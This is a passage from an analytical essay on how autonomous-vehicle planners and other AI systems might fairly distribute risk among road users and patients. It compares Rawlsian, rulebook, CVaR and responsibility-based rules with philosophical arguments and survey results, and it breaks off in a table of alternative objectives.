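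The result of the third step also depends on whether we set aside tied lowest chances all at once or one at a time. Suppose either collision would leave whoever is hit with a 5% chance. If we set aside every 5% at once, only values of 99% remain on both sides, and the car chooses at random between hitting one person and hitting four. If we set them aside one at a time, the next lowest chance is 5% for slowing down and 99% for swerving, so the car swerves and hits the one person. The second procedure is called leximin. Keeling (2018), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, notes that with complete information it saves the greater number when one person is on one side and many are on the other.

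It does so only when the worst-off people on each side are equally badly off. Suppose one manoeuvre gives one person a 1.0% chance of survival and a hundred others a 99% chance each. A second would raise the one person's chance to 1.1% and lower the others' to 2%. Leben's algorithm selects the second manoeuvre, which adds about 97 expected deaths.

Philosophical Disquisitions also reports Leben's replies to two objections. The first is that the rule rewards fragility, because the car tends to spare whoever is least likely to survive being hit, so a cyclist might be safer without a helmet. Leben replies that such dilemmas are rare, so precautions are still worth taking overall. The second objection is that too many people die under the rule. He replies that every consistently applied moral rule has some counterintuitive results, and that people behind the veil might accept this one.

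The last reply seems doubtful. If each bargainer had an equal chance of being any of the five people in the example, slowing down would give them a 24% chance of survival and swerving a 79% chance, so someone who cared only about surviving would choose to swerve. Keeling raises the related problem that survival is plausibly one of the basic goods Rawls wanted to distribute, but a chance of survival may not be. In that case, the bargainers are choosing between gambles.

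*Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* (Daskal, 2015) traces the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls to the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Roughly, the axiom implies that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome can be worth accepting for a real improvement. Harsanyi's bargainers accept such chances, while bargainers who use maximin refuse them.

A weighted sum avoids the bad results in all three cases. In the first, the survey weights favour swerving, and the equality weight would have to be about 35 times the total-risk weight to reverse this. But a weighted sum lacks the protection that makes Leben's rule attractive. Suppose a car must impose either a 50% risk of death on one person or a 0.1% risk on each of a thousand people. Leben's rule spreads the risk, whereas the weighted sum puts all of it on one person because the expected number of deaths is then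 0.5 rather than 1.

If we apply Leben's rule to expected harm in the lane example, the car stays in the centre, where the worst-off person's figure is 2.4 instead of 3.2. But the rule has no term for travel time, so it would keep the car parked if driving at all made the worst-off person slightly less safe.

### Priorities and limits

A planner can put safety first and still get somewhere if it stops trying to reduce a risk that is already low enough. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, combines strict priorities with limits in this way. The designer lists rules in order of priority and gives each one a measure of risk and a threshold. For a plan π and rule *i*, the excess risk is

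eᵢ(π) = max(qᵢ(π) − γᵢ, 0),

where qᵢ(π) is the risk of breaking the rule and γᵢ is the threshold. The planner keeps the plans with the smallest excess on the first rule. Among those, it keeps the plans with the smallest excess on the second, and so on down the list. No improvement on a lower rule can make up for a worse result on a higher one.

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes an earlier planner that ranks road users and reduces their collision risks in that order. Thresholds matter here because, without one, a car that ranked the cyclist first would accept a 10% risk to its passenger to lower the cyclist's risk by one in a billion.

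A threshold can create the opposite problem. Suppose the planner in the lane example gives first priority to the cyclist's expected harm and second priority to the passenger's. If the threshold is 3, moving over would put the cyclist's expected harm 0.2 above it, so the car stays in the centre. If the threshold is 3.5, both positions are acceptable for the cyclist, so the car moves over to protect the passenger. It would move over even if doing so helped the passenger only a hundredth as much, because the planner treats every risk below the threshold as equally good.

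Finding the best plan is difficult when the planner can calculate the risk of any one plan but has no simple formula for risk across the whole range of plans. Wongpiromsarn's algorithm divides the possible plans into groups and tests the one at the centre of each. It assumes the designer knows how quickly risk can change from one plan to another. Suppose the central plan has a risk of 0.010 and the risks of the others in its group can differ from that by at most 0.002. Every plan in the group then has a risk of at least 0.008. If the planner has already found a plan with a risk of 0.007, and the threshold is 0.005, it can discard the whole group. Otherwise it splits the group and tests again.

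When time runs out, the algorithm returns a plan and an upper limit on how much lower the plan's excess risk could have been. This helps a car that has to decide every tenth of a second, but the guarantee is only as accurate as the risk estimates. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) also uses a strict ordering, with rules written in a formal language for requirements that hold over time.

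Designers can also limit the risk to each person without ranking anyone, as Geisslinger and colleagues do with their maximum acceptable risk. This protects individuals but ignores how many people are exposed, so a planner may expose a thousand people to a risk just below the limit but not one person to a risk just above it. The limit also protects only people the car has detected. *Fair navigation planning* (Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that pedestrian detectors miss children considerably more often than adults.

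Brandão and colleagues translate several theories of justice into formulas for mobile robots. Their example is a drone that searches Oxford for survivors after a disaster. Searching the densely populated centre finds many people, but most are students in their twenties, who could probably survive longer without help than older people farther out. A maximin planner maximises the chance of being found for the age group least likely to be found. A planner with a minimum standard might require every age group to have at least a 10% chance, and a prioritarian planner could maximise the sum of the square roots of the groups' chances.

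Brandão and colleagues also warn that strict equality can leave the worse-off group even worse off. Suppose one route gives younger people a 20% chance of being found and older people 5%, while the only equal route gives both groups 4%. A planner that requires equality must choose the equal route, whereas one that requires at least 5% for everyone can choose the unequal one. But if the minimum is 10%, neither route qualifies, and the designer needs a second rule for choosing between them.

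### Averaging the worst outcomes

A rulebook can use a risk measure other than expected harm. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm in the worst few percent of outcomes, and value at risk (VaR) is the harm at the threshold where those outcomes begin. To compare the measures, suppose manoeuvre A has a 1% chance of causing a harm of 1, manoeuvre B has a 20% chance of causing a harm of 0.06, and both otherwise cause no harm.

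| Measure | Manoeuvre A | Manoeuvre B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.010 | 0.012 | A |
| VaR, worst 5% | 0 | 0.06 | A |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.20 | 0.06 | B |
| Worst case | 1 | 0.06 | B |

The worst 5% of A's outcomes consist of the 1% in which somebody dies and another 4% in which nobody is hurt, so their average harm, the CVaR, is 0.2. VaR doesn't count the death. CVaR equals expected harm if we average all the outcomes, and it approaches the worst case as we average a smaller share of the worst outcomes. A designer can therefore use CVaR to be cautious without letting the worst case decide everything regardless of its probability.

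CVaR leads to the same choice as expected harm when collisions are rarer than the share of outcomes we average. In the lane example, somebody gets hurt in fewer than one pass in a million, so even the worst 5% of passes are almost all harmless. CVaR is then twenty times the expected harm, and the car still moves towards the cyclist. If we average only the worst five passes in ten million, the result is 0.6 for staying in the centre and 0.7 for moving over, so the car stays in the centre. But estimating such rare outcomes reliably would take an enormous amount of data. CVaR is more useful for things that go wrong often, such as following too closely. Wongpiromsarn applies it to headway and comfort as well as collisions in a simulated motorway merge.

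The measure also doesn't show who suffers the worst outcomes. If a planner calculates CVaR for total harm, it can't distinguish a manoeuvre that always endangers the same cyclist from one that might endanger any of ten. To share risk between people, the planner needs a separate figure for each person.

### Whose view of the risk

Those figures may depend on whose information the planner uses. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that the risk between two road users is asymmetric in two ways. First, the same collision can hurt one of them much more, as when the front of one car hits another car's door. Second, one may be better able to predict the other. For example, an automated car overtaking through a slower driver's blind spot may detect that driver's vehicle clearly and rate cutting in as safe, while the driver finds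 it alarming.

Tolksdorf and colleagues write that the Munich planner accounts for neither asymmetry. They seem to be wrong about severity, because the planner's harm model gives very different values for a cyclist and a car passenger. But the planner does estimate every collision probability from the car's own predictions.

Their planner can minimise any of three risk costs, along with departures from its intended path and speed:

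- Egoistic: Jₑ = (w/N) × Σ γ(t) R(car, o, t)
- Altruistic: Jₐ = (w/N) × Σ γ(t) R(o, car, t)
- Collective: J꜀ = (Jₑ + Jₐ)/2

Each sum covers all *N* other road users *o* and every time step *t* in the plan. R(car, o, t) is the car's risk from road user *o*, estimated from the car's viewpoint, and R(o, car, t) is that road user's risk from the car, estimated from the road user's viewpoint. γ(t) adjusts for how far ahead *t* is, and *w* sets how much risk counts relative to the car's other aims.

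The collective cost adds up everyone's risks and has no term for equality or for the worst-off person. It is a form of the utilitarian sum with a new way of estimating the risks. Because it divides by the number of road users, it gives each person's risk less weight on a crowded street, as the Munich planner does.

To estimate someone else's view, the car assumes that the person expects it to follow its planned path, give or take some error. Models of how people predict an automated car's movements are still at an early stage, so the researchers set the size of this error by hand to low, moderate or high. They tested the planner in 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 at merges and 65 from recorded motorway traffic. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the others.

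The choice of cost function changed how the car drove. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left before another vehicle reached the junction, while the altruistic and collective cars waited for it to pass. In a merging scenario, the collective car took a narrow gap when the other vehicles could predict its behavior well and waited for a larger gap when they couldn't.

Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective cost lowered the risk cost of each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. Tolksdorf and colleagues also report that overall risk was equal or lower with the collective cost in every comparison, and that it improved most when other road users could predict the car well. The percentages alone don't show this, because they have different baselines. The car lost little time, travelling on average about 1% less far than the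 egoistic car at the T-junctions.

The purely altruistic setting performed worst overall. It put the car at much greater risk without consistently making other people safer than the collective setting did. This is probably because of how the planner estimates other people's risks. It takes each driver's viewpoint, from which the car's movements are uncertain but the driver's own are not. The altruistic planner therefore treats its best guess about that driver's movements as certain. At the T-junctions, the altruistic car came closer to other vehicles on average than the egoistic one. An altruistic planner could still use all the information the car has, so the result is weak evidence against putting other people first.

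The simulations are also limited because the other vehicles never react to the car, so their drivers' uncertainty can't cause a crash. In real traffic, a driver who doesn't know what a car will do may brake suddenly or swerve, which is a good reason to count that uncertainty. In the simulations, it affects the results only through numbers the researchers chose. The improvements are reductions in a modelled cost, and nobody has shown that they would lead to fewer injuries.

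The model also assumes that other people are right on average about where the car is going, so it leaves out a driver who wrongly expects the car to stop. The team simplified how severity changes with viewpoint and expects a fuller model to show more asymmetry.

### Training a car to stay within a limit

Li and Okhrin's planner, EthicAR, learns how to share risk through reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. EthicAR earns reward for speed, progress and reaching its destination, and loses some for jerky driving and collisions. Each action also gets a risk score, which combines total risk, equality and maximin as the Munich planner does. The system must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cumulative risk score below a limit.

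During training, the software multiplies any cost above the limit by a penalty and subtracts the result from the reward. The penalty rises if the cost stays above the limit and shrinks if the cost falls below it. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the software also replays the experiences it predicted least accurately more often than the others.

Li and Okhrin trained the system on 1,300 scenarios recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others. The selfish version counts only the risk to the car. The table gives average risks for the strictest limit, 0.6, except for the two versions that had no limit.

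| Version | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Ethical cost subtracted from the reward, no limit | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Selfish cost with a limit | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Ethical cost with a limit | 0.071 | 0.029 |

As in the Munich simulations, most of the improvement came from considering risk at all. The ethical version was also safer for the car than the selfish one, which suggests that protecting other people doesn't have to endanger the passenger. But with the loosest limit, the selfish version was slightly safer for the car. The same limit may be stricter for one version because it applies to a different quantity in each.

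The difference between 0.071 and 0.099 is small compared with the standard deviation across scenarios, which was about 0.07 for both versions. The difference also depended on the training method. Without the special replay, the ethical version put others at slightly more risk than the selfish one at this limit, 0.165 compared with 0.154.

The limit applies to the average cost of a whole policy, whereas a maximum acceptable risk applies to each person. The system could meet the cost limit by driving very safely most of the time and occasionally exposing one cyclist to great danger. The cost includes the worst possible harm, which discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

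In one test, EthicAR stayed behind a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic, while the version without a risk cost tried to squeeze past. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result for a similar case, in which a car is behind a cyclist travelling at 5 km/h, with no oncoming traffic but with road markings that forbid overtaking. The paper's framework scores four candidate paths rather than planning one. The scores measure how well each path fits the reasons of a policymaker who wants the car to stay in its lane, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants space and doesn't like being followed. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scores highest and staying behind scores lowest.

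The constants largely explain this result. If distances are in metres and times in seconds, passing one metre too close lowers the cyclist's score by 18%. Following for one second too long also lowers it by 18%, and following for ten seconds too long lowers it by 86%. The framework also averages each score over the whole path, so a brief, dangerous pass barely changes the score for a long path. The formula leaves out the probability of a collision and the severity of an injury, which are needed to judge whether the pass was worth the risk.

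Suryana and colleagues add a balance factor that is highest when everyone's reasons have equal weight and zero if anyone's reasons have no weight. But the factor depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every path's score by the same number. Unless it is zero, it can't change which path scores highest, and a designer can use it only to check whether the weights are lopsided.

No company appears to have disclosed using any of these kinds of rule in its cars. Waymo's published recordings show how traffic moved around its cars, but not how its planner weighs one person's risk against another's. In 2014 Dmitri Dolgov and Chris Urmson, who worked on Google's self-driving cars, received a patent on controlling a car's position within its lane, though a patent doesn't prove that any car uses the method. Outsiders can measure how much room a company's cars leave for cyclists, but that won't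 identify the rule, because different rules can leave the same room. In the lane example, Leben's algorithm, a strict limit for the cyclist and CVaR with a small enough tail all keep the car in the centre.

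## Reasons to give some people more risk than others

Equal risk can be unfair when people differ in what they gain from the trip, whether they accepted the risk, or whether they caused it. Most of the planning rules described so far would treat the cyclist and the passenger alike if they faced the same risk. But the passenger ordered the car and benefits from the ride, while the cyclist is only endangered by it. Most people would also think it mattered if somebody else had caused the danger by running into the road.

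### Why imposing a risk needs a reason

In Lenman's example, a victim of Russian roulette can object even if the gun doesn't fire. Smith adds, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, that the shooter violates the victim's rights even if the victim sleeps through it and never finds out, and that a bystander could use force to stop the shooter. We therefore seem to have a right against being put at risk as well as against being harmed.

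Taken literally, a right not to be put at risk would forbid almost everything people do. Making toast has a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, and driving through a town slightly increases the risk to everyone in it. In 1974 Robert Nozick asked how low the probability of a harm must be for imposing it not to violate anyone's rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, he doubted that we could set a threshold. People who believe in such rights think that stealing even a penny violates them. If they set no lower limit for certain harms, it is hard to see why they should set one for probabilities.

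Smith describes two more problems with a threshold. First, the shooter could pick one revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which is loaded with a bullet. The risk might then be lower than that of many ordinary activities, but playing roulette on a stranger would still be wrong. Second, in an example from David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would face a one in 1,000 chance of harm, or in a river with a million people downstream, who would each face a one in a million chance. A threshold between the two figures would permit only the river, although there is a 63% chance that somebody downstream would be harmed. A car company could use the same threshold to excuse a large fleet.

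Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested that intentions explain the difference between playing roulette and making toast, and McCarthy developed the idea. The shooter intends to impose a risk, while the person making toast only foresees one. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken. Somebody offers him a slice of toast if he plays the 100,000-revolver version on a stranger. He wants only the toast, but accepting would be hardly any better than playing for fun.

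McCarthy thinks that every imposed risk infringes a right, but that a good enough reason can justify it. Smith doubts that wanting toast could ever justify infringing a right. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, proposes two rights that limit each other. Everyone has a right not to be exposed to serious risks without sufficient reason, and a limited right to act in ways that put others at some risk. This seems closer to how people live, but someone still has to set the limits. Sune Holm argues in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* that without an adequate threshold, the problem of paralysis seems fatal to any right against risk.

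Hardly any of these philosophers consider giving up driving. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* observes that most would reject a theory that forbade driving rather than ask whether driving might sometimes be wrong.

### A fair exchange of risks

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson starts from the presumption that nobody may expose you to a risk, and asks what could override it. He develops his answer through five rules, using each to correct the one before.

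1. The total benefit must outweigh the risk. This would let us endanger one person purely for the benefit of others.
2. The exposed person must gain more than she risks. But someone in Stockholm gains nothing from most strangers' driving, so she could veto all traffic.
3. Alternatively, several people may run the same risk as part of a system that benefits her. You may drive past me if I may drive past you.
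4. People may also exchange different risks. I may live near a factory whose product you use, while you live near one whose product I use.
5. The system must also be equitable. Rule 4 would allow a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

Hansson's final rule permits exposing a person to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". It requires a justification to each exposed person, which a favourable total of risks and benefits can't provide. Hansson gives the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. Sending in the only competent repairman would give him a 90% chance of dying, while releasing the gas would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance. Hansson thinks a rational decision-maker could refuse to send the repairman, even though releasing the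 gas adds about nine expected deaths. That is a lot of expected deaths to add in order to spare one person. The example leaves out whether the repairman agreed to do such work and what he gets for it, both of which seem to matter under Hansson's own rule.

People like Jeb, the farmer who lives under a flight path and never flies, are a problem for Hansson's rule. Endörfer notes that many real activities divide people into those who expect to gain and those who expect to lose. Under rule 3, Jeb could object to the flights. Under rules 4 and 5, the airline can reply that he benefits from other risky things, such as ambulances and the factories that make his medicine. But the airline could give the same reply for any risk it wanted to add, as long as Jeb still benefited overall from living in society.

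A stricter reading would avoid this by requiring each new activity to give the people it endangers a fair share of the benefits it adds. A robotaxi company then couldn't justify the risk to a cyclist by citing the benefits of ambulances. It would have to offer her a benefit that its own cars produce, most obviously a safer street.

### Passengers chose the car

In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey asks how companies should distribute safety while driverless and human-driven vehicles share the roads. In one of his cases, a small car carrying two people has swerved to avoid an animal and stopped across a country road. A driverless SUV with one occupant can't stop in time, and a truck is coming the other way.

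| The SUV's choice | Its occupant | The two people in the small car | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in its lane | 10% chance of a moderately serious injury | The passenger almost certainly dies | About 1 |
| Hit a concrete wall | 2% chance of death, 30% of serious injury | Unhurt | 0.02 |
| Cross in front of the truck | 10% chance of a minor injury | 63% chance that both die | About 1.3 |

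The 63% is the 70% chance that the truck swerves into the small car multiplied by the 90% chance that this kills both people. An SUV that put its own occupant first would cross in front of the truck. It would probably escape without touching anything, and the crash would involve only human-driven vehicles.

Berkey thinks cars should distribute the risks of the road equally among everyone motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a compelling moral reason not to. Such reasons include reducing everyone's risk and reducing total harm. Because reducing total harm takes priority, his principle often leads to the same choice as utilitarianism. He argues that the two rarely conflict between people in vehicles, since nobody knows beforehand whether they will be in the SUV or the small car. An exception would be someone who always travels a dangerous road in the same direction.

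Berkey's main worry is that if driverless cars are expensive and protect their occupants first, rich people will be able to buy safety partly at the expense of people who can't afford to switch. He agrees that someone who switches to a safer vehicle makes the roads safer for others and might deserve some priority in return, but he thinks they could claim this priority only if everyone could afford to switch. Robotaxis make the problem less severe because people can pay for a single ride, though Berkey expects that using them for every journey will for some time cost more than running an ordinary car.

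Berkey treats pedestrians and cyclists differently. Pedestrians put hardly anyone else at risk, and cyclists put others at much less risk than drivers do. People who introduce a serious risk for their own benefit should, where possible, bear more of it. It might therefore be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even to save several occupants. He doesn't defend this view in detail, but it gives a reason for keeping the car in the centre of its lane in the cyclist example, even though moving over would slightly lower total expected harm.

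One objection is that companies already sell large SUVs, which protect the people inside and endanger those in smaller cars. Berkey replies that this is troubling too, and that we overlook it because one company's refusal to sell them would change little. He concludes that no company may be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their occupants, but that once one does, it is probably permissible for others to follow, because their customers would otherwise go to the competitor and nobody would be safer.

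This permission assumes that almost every customer would leave. If one in five would stay with a company whose cars shared the risk fairly, the company would still protect people by refusing to copy its rivals. It would also be odd if a company could escape a serious obligation by waiting a few weeks for a rival to break it. Berkey would prefer the law to require all companies to program their cars to minimise harm, at least roughly, which would remove the problem.

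### Who created the danger

Three students who are racing each other jump over a wall into the road, and a truck driver can't brake in time. She can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where Sven is walking. Minimising expected deaths favours hitting Sven, but Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2020), thinks hitting him would be wrong because the students' recklessness created the danger.

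Kauppinen calls the students liable, which means they have lost their right not to suffer this harm, not that they deserve it. The idea comes from Jeff McMahan's work on self-defence. According to Kauppinen, people are liable for a dangerous situation if they could have known that their action carried a real risk of creating it, had a reasonable alternative, and acted voluntarily. Other things being equal, whoever controls the vehicle should direct the risk towards the liable party, ideally in proportion to their responsibility.

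The first condition matters in a second case. Three marathon runners follow a misleading sign, jump over a barrier and land in front of a car. They caused the danger just as the students did, but they had good reason to believe the road was closed to traffic. They aren't liable, so the driver should steer towards the lone pedestrian to save the larger number. The students would also be excused if they were running from a terrorist attack and had no reasonable alternative.

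Kauppinen applies the same reasoning to passengers. In one example, Jerry looks after his self-driving car well, but a freak fault sends it towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit her or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry chose to travel by car and should have known that cars sometimes endanger bystanders, so he has a low degree of liability, while Janey has none. A human driver might have special permission to save their own life, but a programmer is a third party with no special reason to favour Jerry. Kauppinen therefore thinks the car should put the larger share of the risk on him. Since the car must endanger one of them, it could draw lots, perhaps with a four-fifths chance of endangering Jerry and a one-fifth chance of endangering Janey.

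Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object to blaming someone like Jerry, who did only what other users do and was simply unlucky. Kauppinen replies that this shows only that Jerry isn't to blame, whereas liability is about who should fairly bear a burden. A further reply is that if every user takes the same gamble, it would be fair for all of them to share the burden, and programming every car to protect bystanders does this in advance. Each user accepts a very small extra risk in return for being able to ride.

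The four-fifths figure is harder to defend. Kauppinen offers it only as a possibility, and he doesn't explain why a low degree of liability should make Jerry's share four times as large as Janey's. His conditions also excuse more passengers than his example suggests. A child in the back seat didn't choose to travel by car, and a blind passenger in a town without buses may have had no reasonable alternative.

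A car can't reliably detect any of this. Kauppinen concludes that people are better placed to do so, because they are fairly good at telling recklessness from bad luck. He suggests that human drivers might have to take over in crowded areas, although this would probably lead to more accidents. But Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, note that human drivers in an accident mostly react quickly and emotionally. Someone with half a second to act is unlikely to consider what three runners could have known. Extra deaths would be hard to justify for an ability that drivers would rarely have time to use.

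### A discount for responsibility

The Munich planner uses a simpler form of the same idea. Each road user *i* gets a responsibility value rᵢ of at least 0 and less than 1. The planner subtracts rᵢRᵢ from the total-risk part of the score, where Rᵢ is that person's risk. If rᵢ is 0.3, a risk of 0.010 counts as 0.007. Geisslinger and colleagues don't allow a value of 1, because the car would then ignore the person completely.

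They name three sources of responsibility.

- **Breaking traffic rules.** The planner calculates the area that each road user could reach both physically and legally. Someone who could collide with the car only by leaving the legal area is responsible to some degree.
- **Mass and speed.** People in motor vehicles get a small value however well they behave, because heavy, fast vehicles cause most of the danger on the road. The value depends on the vehicle's mass.
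- **Room to act.** A driver who runs into the back of another car usually had more options than the driver in front.

The second source is close to Berkey's reason for protecting cyclists, and it can decide the lane example. Moving towards the cyclist lowers the passenger's risk by 0.9 and raises the cyclist's by 0.8, so the car would move if only total risk mattered. Once the passenger's responsibility is above about 0.11, the reduction in the passenger's risk counts for less than 0.8 and the car stays in the centre.

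The first source is more troublesome. Suppose a pedestrian runs into the road illegally, and the car has two options. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the passenger has zero responsibility.

| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian's risk | Passenger's risk | Total without discount | Total if the pedestrian's responsibility is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.0110 | 0.0080 |
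| Brake and swerve | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.0100 | 0.0088 |

The discount makes the car stay in its lane instead of swerving to spare the pedestrian most of the danger. That may be fair if the pedestrian was looking at a phone, but a pedestrian running from an attacker crosses the same legal boundary and gets the same discount, even though Kauppinen's conditions would excuse them. Geisslinger and colleagues raise both cases themselves and reply that a car has to work with the information it can reasonably get.

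The reply shows why the car will make mistakes, but not which mistakes are preferable. Applying the discount takes protection away from some people who did nothing wrong, including children chasing a ball. Without it, careless pedestrians get more protection than they may deserve, which puts more risk on the passenger. The second mistake seems less serious, since the passenger is protected by the car's steel body and chose to travel by car. A designer could therefore keep the discount for motor vehicles and set pedestrians' responsibility to zero.

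Geisslinger and colleagues also hope the discount will discourage people from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. It probably won't, because pedestrians can't see the value the planner has assigned and will go by whether such cars usually stop.

The formula needs correcting as well. The total-risk term is an average, but the published responsibility term is a plain sum. With five risks on the list, the combined score on these two terms would therefore improve when the car put anyone whose responsibility is above 0.2 in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues clearly don't want this, and dividing both terms by the number of risks prevents it. Even then, the equality term causes a similar problem, because it improves when the lowest risk on the list rises towards the others. With the survey weights of 0.53 and 0.12, the score improves when the car puts the safest person in more danger,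 if that person's responsibility is above about 0.55. A truck driver who has run a red light could be both the safest person and that responsible. The 2,000 simulated scenarios left responsibility out, so neither fault could have appeared in them.

### What people say they would accept

In 2016 Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan reported that people in the United States approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a greater number of people, and wanted others to buy them. But they would rather ride in cars that protected them no matter who else was harmed. If people choose cars this way in practice, a company that shares risk fairly will lose customers.

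Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked about ordinary driving instead. Participants from a representative German sample saw a self-driving car between two other road users and could move it left or right in 99 steps. The chance of a crash was very small. It was lowest in the middle and rose steeply towards either side. Any crash would kill everyone in the vehicles involved. Some participants imagined being in the self-driving car, while others saw it empty.

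On average, both groups moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, by about two of the 99 steps for each additional person. People who imagined being inside responded much like those who saw an empty car, so they accepted a somewhat higher chance of dying to protect a larger group. They probably understood this, because in a follow-up, 50 of 57 people correctly identified the picture in which their own risk was lowest.

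Respondents gave cyclists slightly more room than they gave a car with one occupant, although the difference was clear only when the vehicle on the other side held four or five people. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the smaller risk cyclists impose on others could justify this, and Berkey gives the same reason. The result can't be because cyclists are easier to hurt, since every crash in the survey was fatal.

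The results are encouraging, but they don't show that the conflict found in 2016 disappears when outcomes are uncertain. The earlier survey asked which car people would want for themselves, whereas the German one asked where a car should drive. Someone could answer the second question generously and still buy the protective car. Only 1,807 of the 4,104 participants answered both control questions correctly and stayed in the study, so the final sample may also be less representative than the original.

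Other surveys seem to support a discount for responsibility. Paulo and colleagues report that in the Moral Machine experiment, people who obeyed the law were 35 percentage points more likely to be spared than people who broke it, while pedestrians were only 10 points more likely to be spared than passengers. But people of high social status were also 35 points more likely to be spared than people of low status. If the preference for sparing law-abiding people were enough to justify a rule, so would the preference for high status be, and hardly anyone would want cars to act on that. We therefore need another reason to accept one preference and reject the other. Kauppinen's argument provides one, since people can usually choose whether to run into the road but not whether to be poor.

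Krügel and Uhl suggest that an algorithm trained on the judgements of a representative sample could help build a consensus about risk. Paulo and colleagues add that moral philosophers' intuitions don't seem to be more reliable than other people's, which is another reason to consult the public. But they say that new laws must respect constitutional rights and that a majority shouldn't decide against an identifiable minority. If 70% of a population is old, for example, a vote to save the old rather than the young has little authority.

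In many cities, most people drive and few cycle, so an average of everyone's survey answers will mostly reflect the views of people who rarely cycle. A survey could still help to choose among rules that each group has good reason to accept, but it can't show that cyclists have accepted a rule that most of them opposed.

### Better than what?

Germany's ethics commission required automated cars to do less harm than human drivers, a condition it called a "positive balance of risks." The invented figures below show how many people are seriously injured each year in a large city. Both programs would meet the commission's condition.

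| Group | Human drivers | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 600 | 300 | 380 |
| Pedestrians | 250 | 200 | 200 |
| Cyclists | 150 | 200 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |

Program A reduces the total by 30% but injures a third more cyclists than human drivers do. The cyclists could reject it under Hansson's rule, because it makes other people safer by putting cyclists at greater risk. It also breaks the European expert group's limit on harm to each category of road user. Checking the balance separately for each group would catch this problem.

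That check isn't enough to make a program fair, however. Suppose a third program, C, also reduced the total to 700, but with 315 injuries to people in cars, 240 to pedestrians and 145 to cyclists. Every group would be better off than today, and Berkey considers the objection that nobody could therefore complain. He agrees that we should prefer such a program to keeping human drivers, but denies that these are the only options. If program B is available and prevents just as many injuries, pedestrians and cyclists can ask why people in cars should get nearly all the benefit of C.

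A company may reply that customers would refuse to buy cars with program B, and that everyone would then lose the benefit. Berkey thinks companies should first try explaining to customers how much safer they would be even in a car that shared risk fairly. In this example, people in cars would still suffer 37% fewer injuries than now. The German survey gives some reason to think such an explanation could work.

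The comparison with human drivers will also become less useful over time. Paulo and colleagues expect that once most cars drive themselves, people will forget the accidents human drivers used to cause and judge the cars by the accidents that remain. Programming that was acceptable in 2023 might no longer be acceptable in 2033.

In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's cars with human drivers in the same cities, using 56.7 million miles that the cars had driven without a human driver through January 2025. The cars were in 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. Waymo's cars therefore seem to have made the roads safer without shifting harm onto people outside the cars. The reduction was somewhat smaller for cyclists than for pedestrians, but there were so few injuries that the difference could be due to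 chance.

These figures use human drivers as the baseline, so they can't show whether different programming would have protected cyclists better with little added risk to passengers. A good record should also include crashes that a driverless car causes without hitting anything. In Berkey's country road example, if the SUV crosses in front of the truck and two people die behind it, a count of the crashes in which driverless cars hit something would leave out those deaths.

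## Objectives for AI systems that impose small risks on many people

A self-driving car's planner lists the people near it and estimates each one's risk, but most other AI systems have no such list. Developers usually train a chatbot, a hiring tool or a medical app to do well on average over many examples, and that average doesn't show who is harmed.

Suppose ten million people use a medical app for a year, and the only harm it can cause is death. In version A, everyone runs a one-in-a-million risk. In version B, one user in ten thousand runs a one-in-a-hundred risk, perhaps because the app misses a rare drug interaction, and everyone else is safe. The average risk in version B is 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000, the same as in version A, so we should expect ten deaths from either. An objective that minimises average harm gives both versions the same score, and would rank version B higher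 if its expected deaths fell from ten to 9.9.

A utilitarian would accept this. For an ex ante contractualist, the strongest complaint against version B is 10,000 times as strong as any complaint against version A.

### Other things to minimise

Machine learning offers several alternatives to minimizing average harm. In the table, Lᵢ is the expected harm to person *i*, *n* is the number of people and L_g is the average harm in group *g*. The last two columns show each objective applied to the two versions of the app.

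| Objective | Formula | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Minimise (L₁ + … + Lₙ)/n | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
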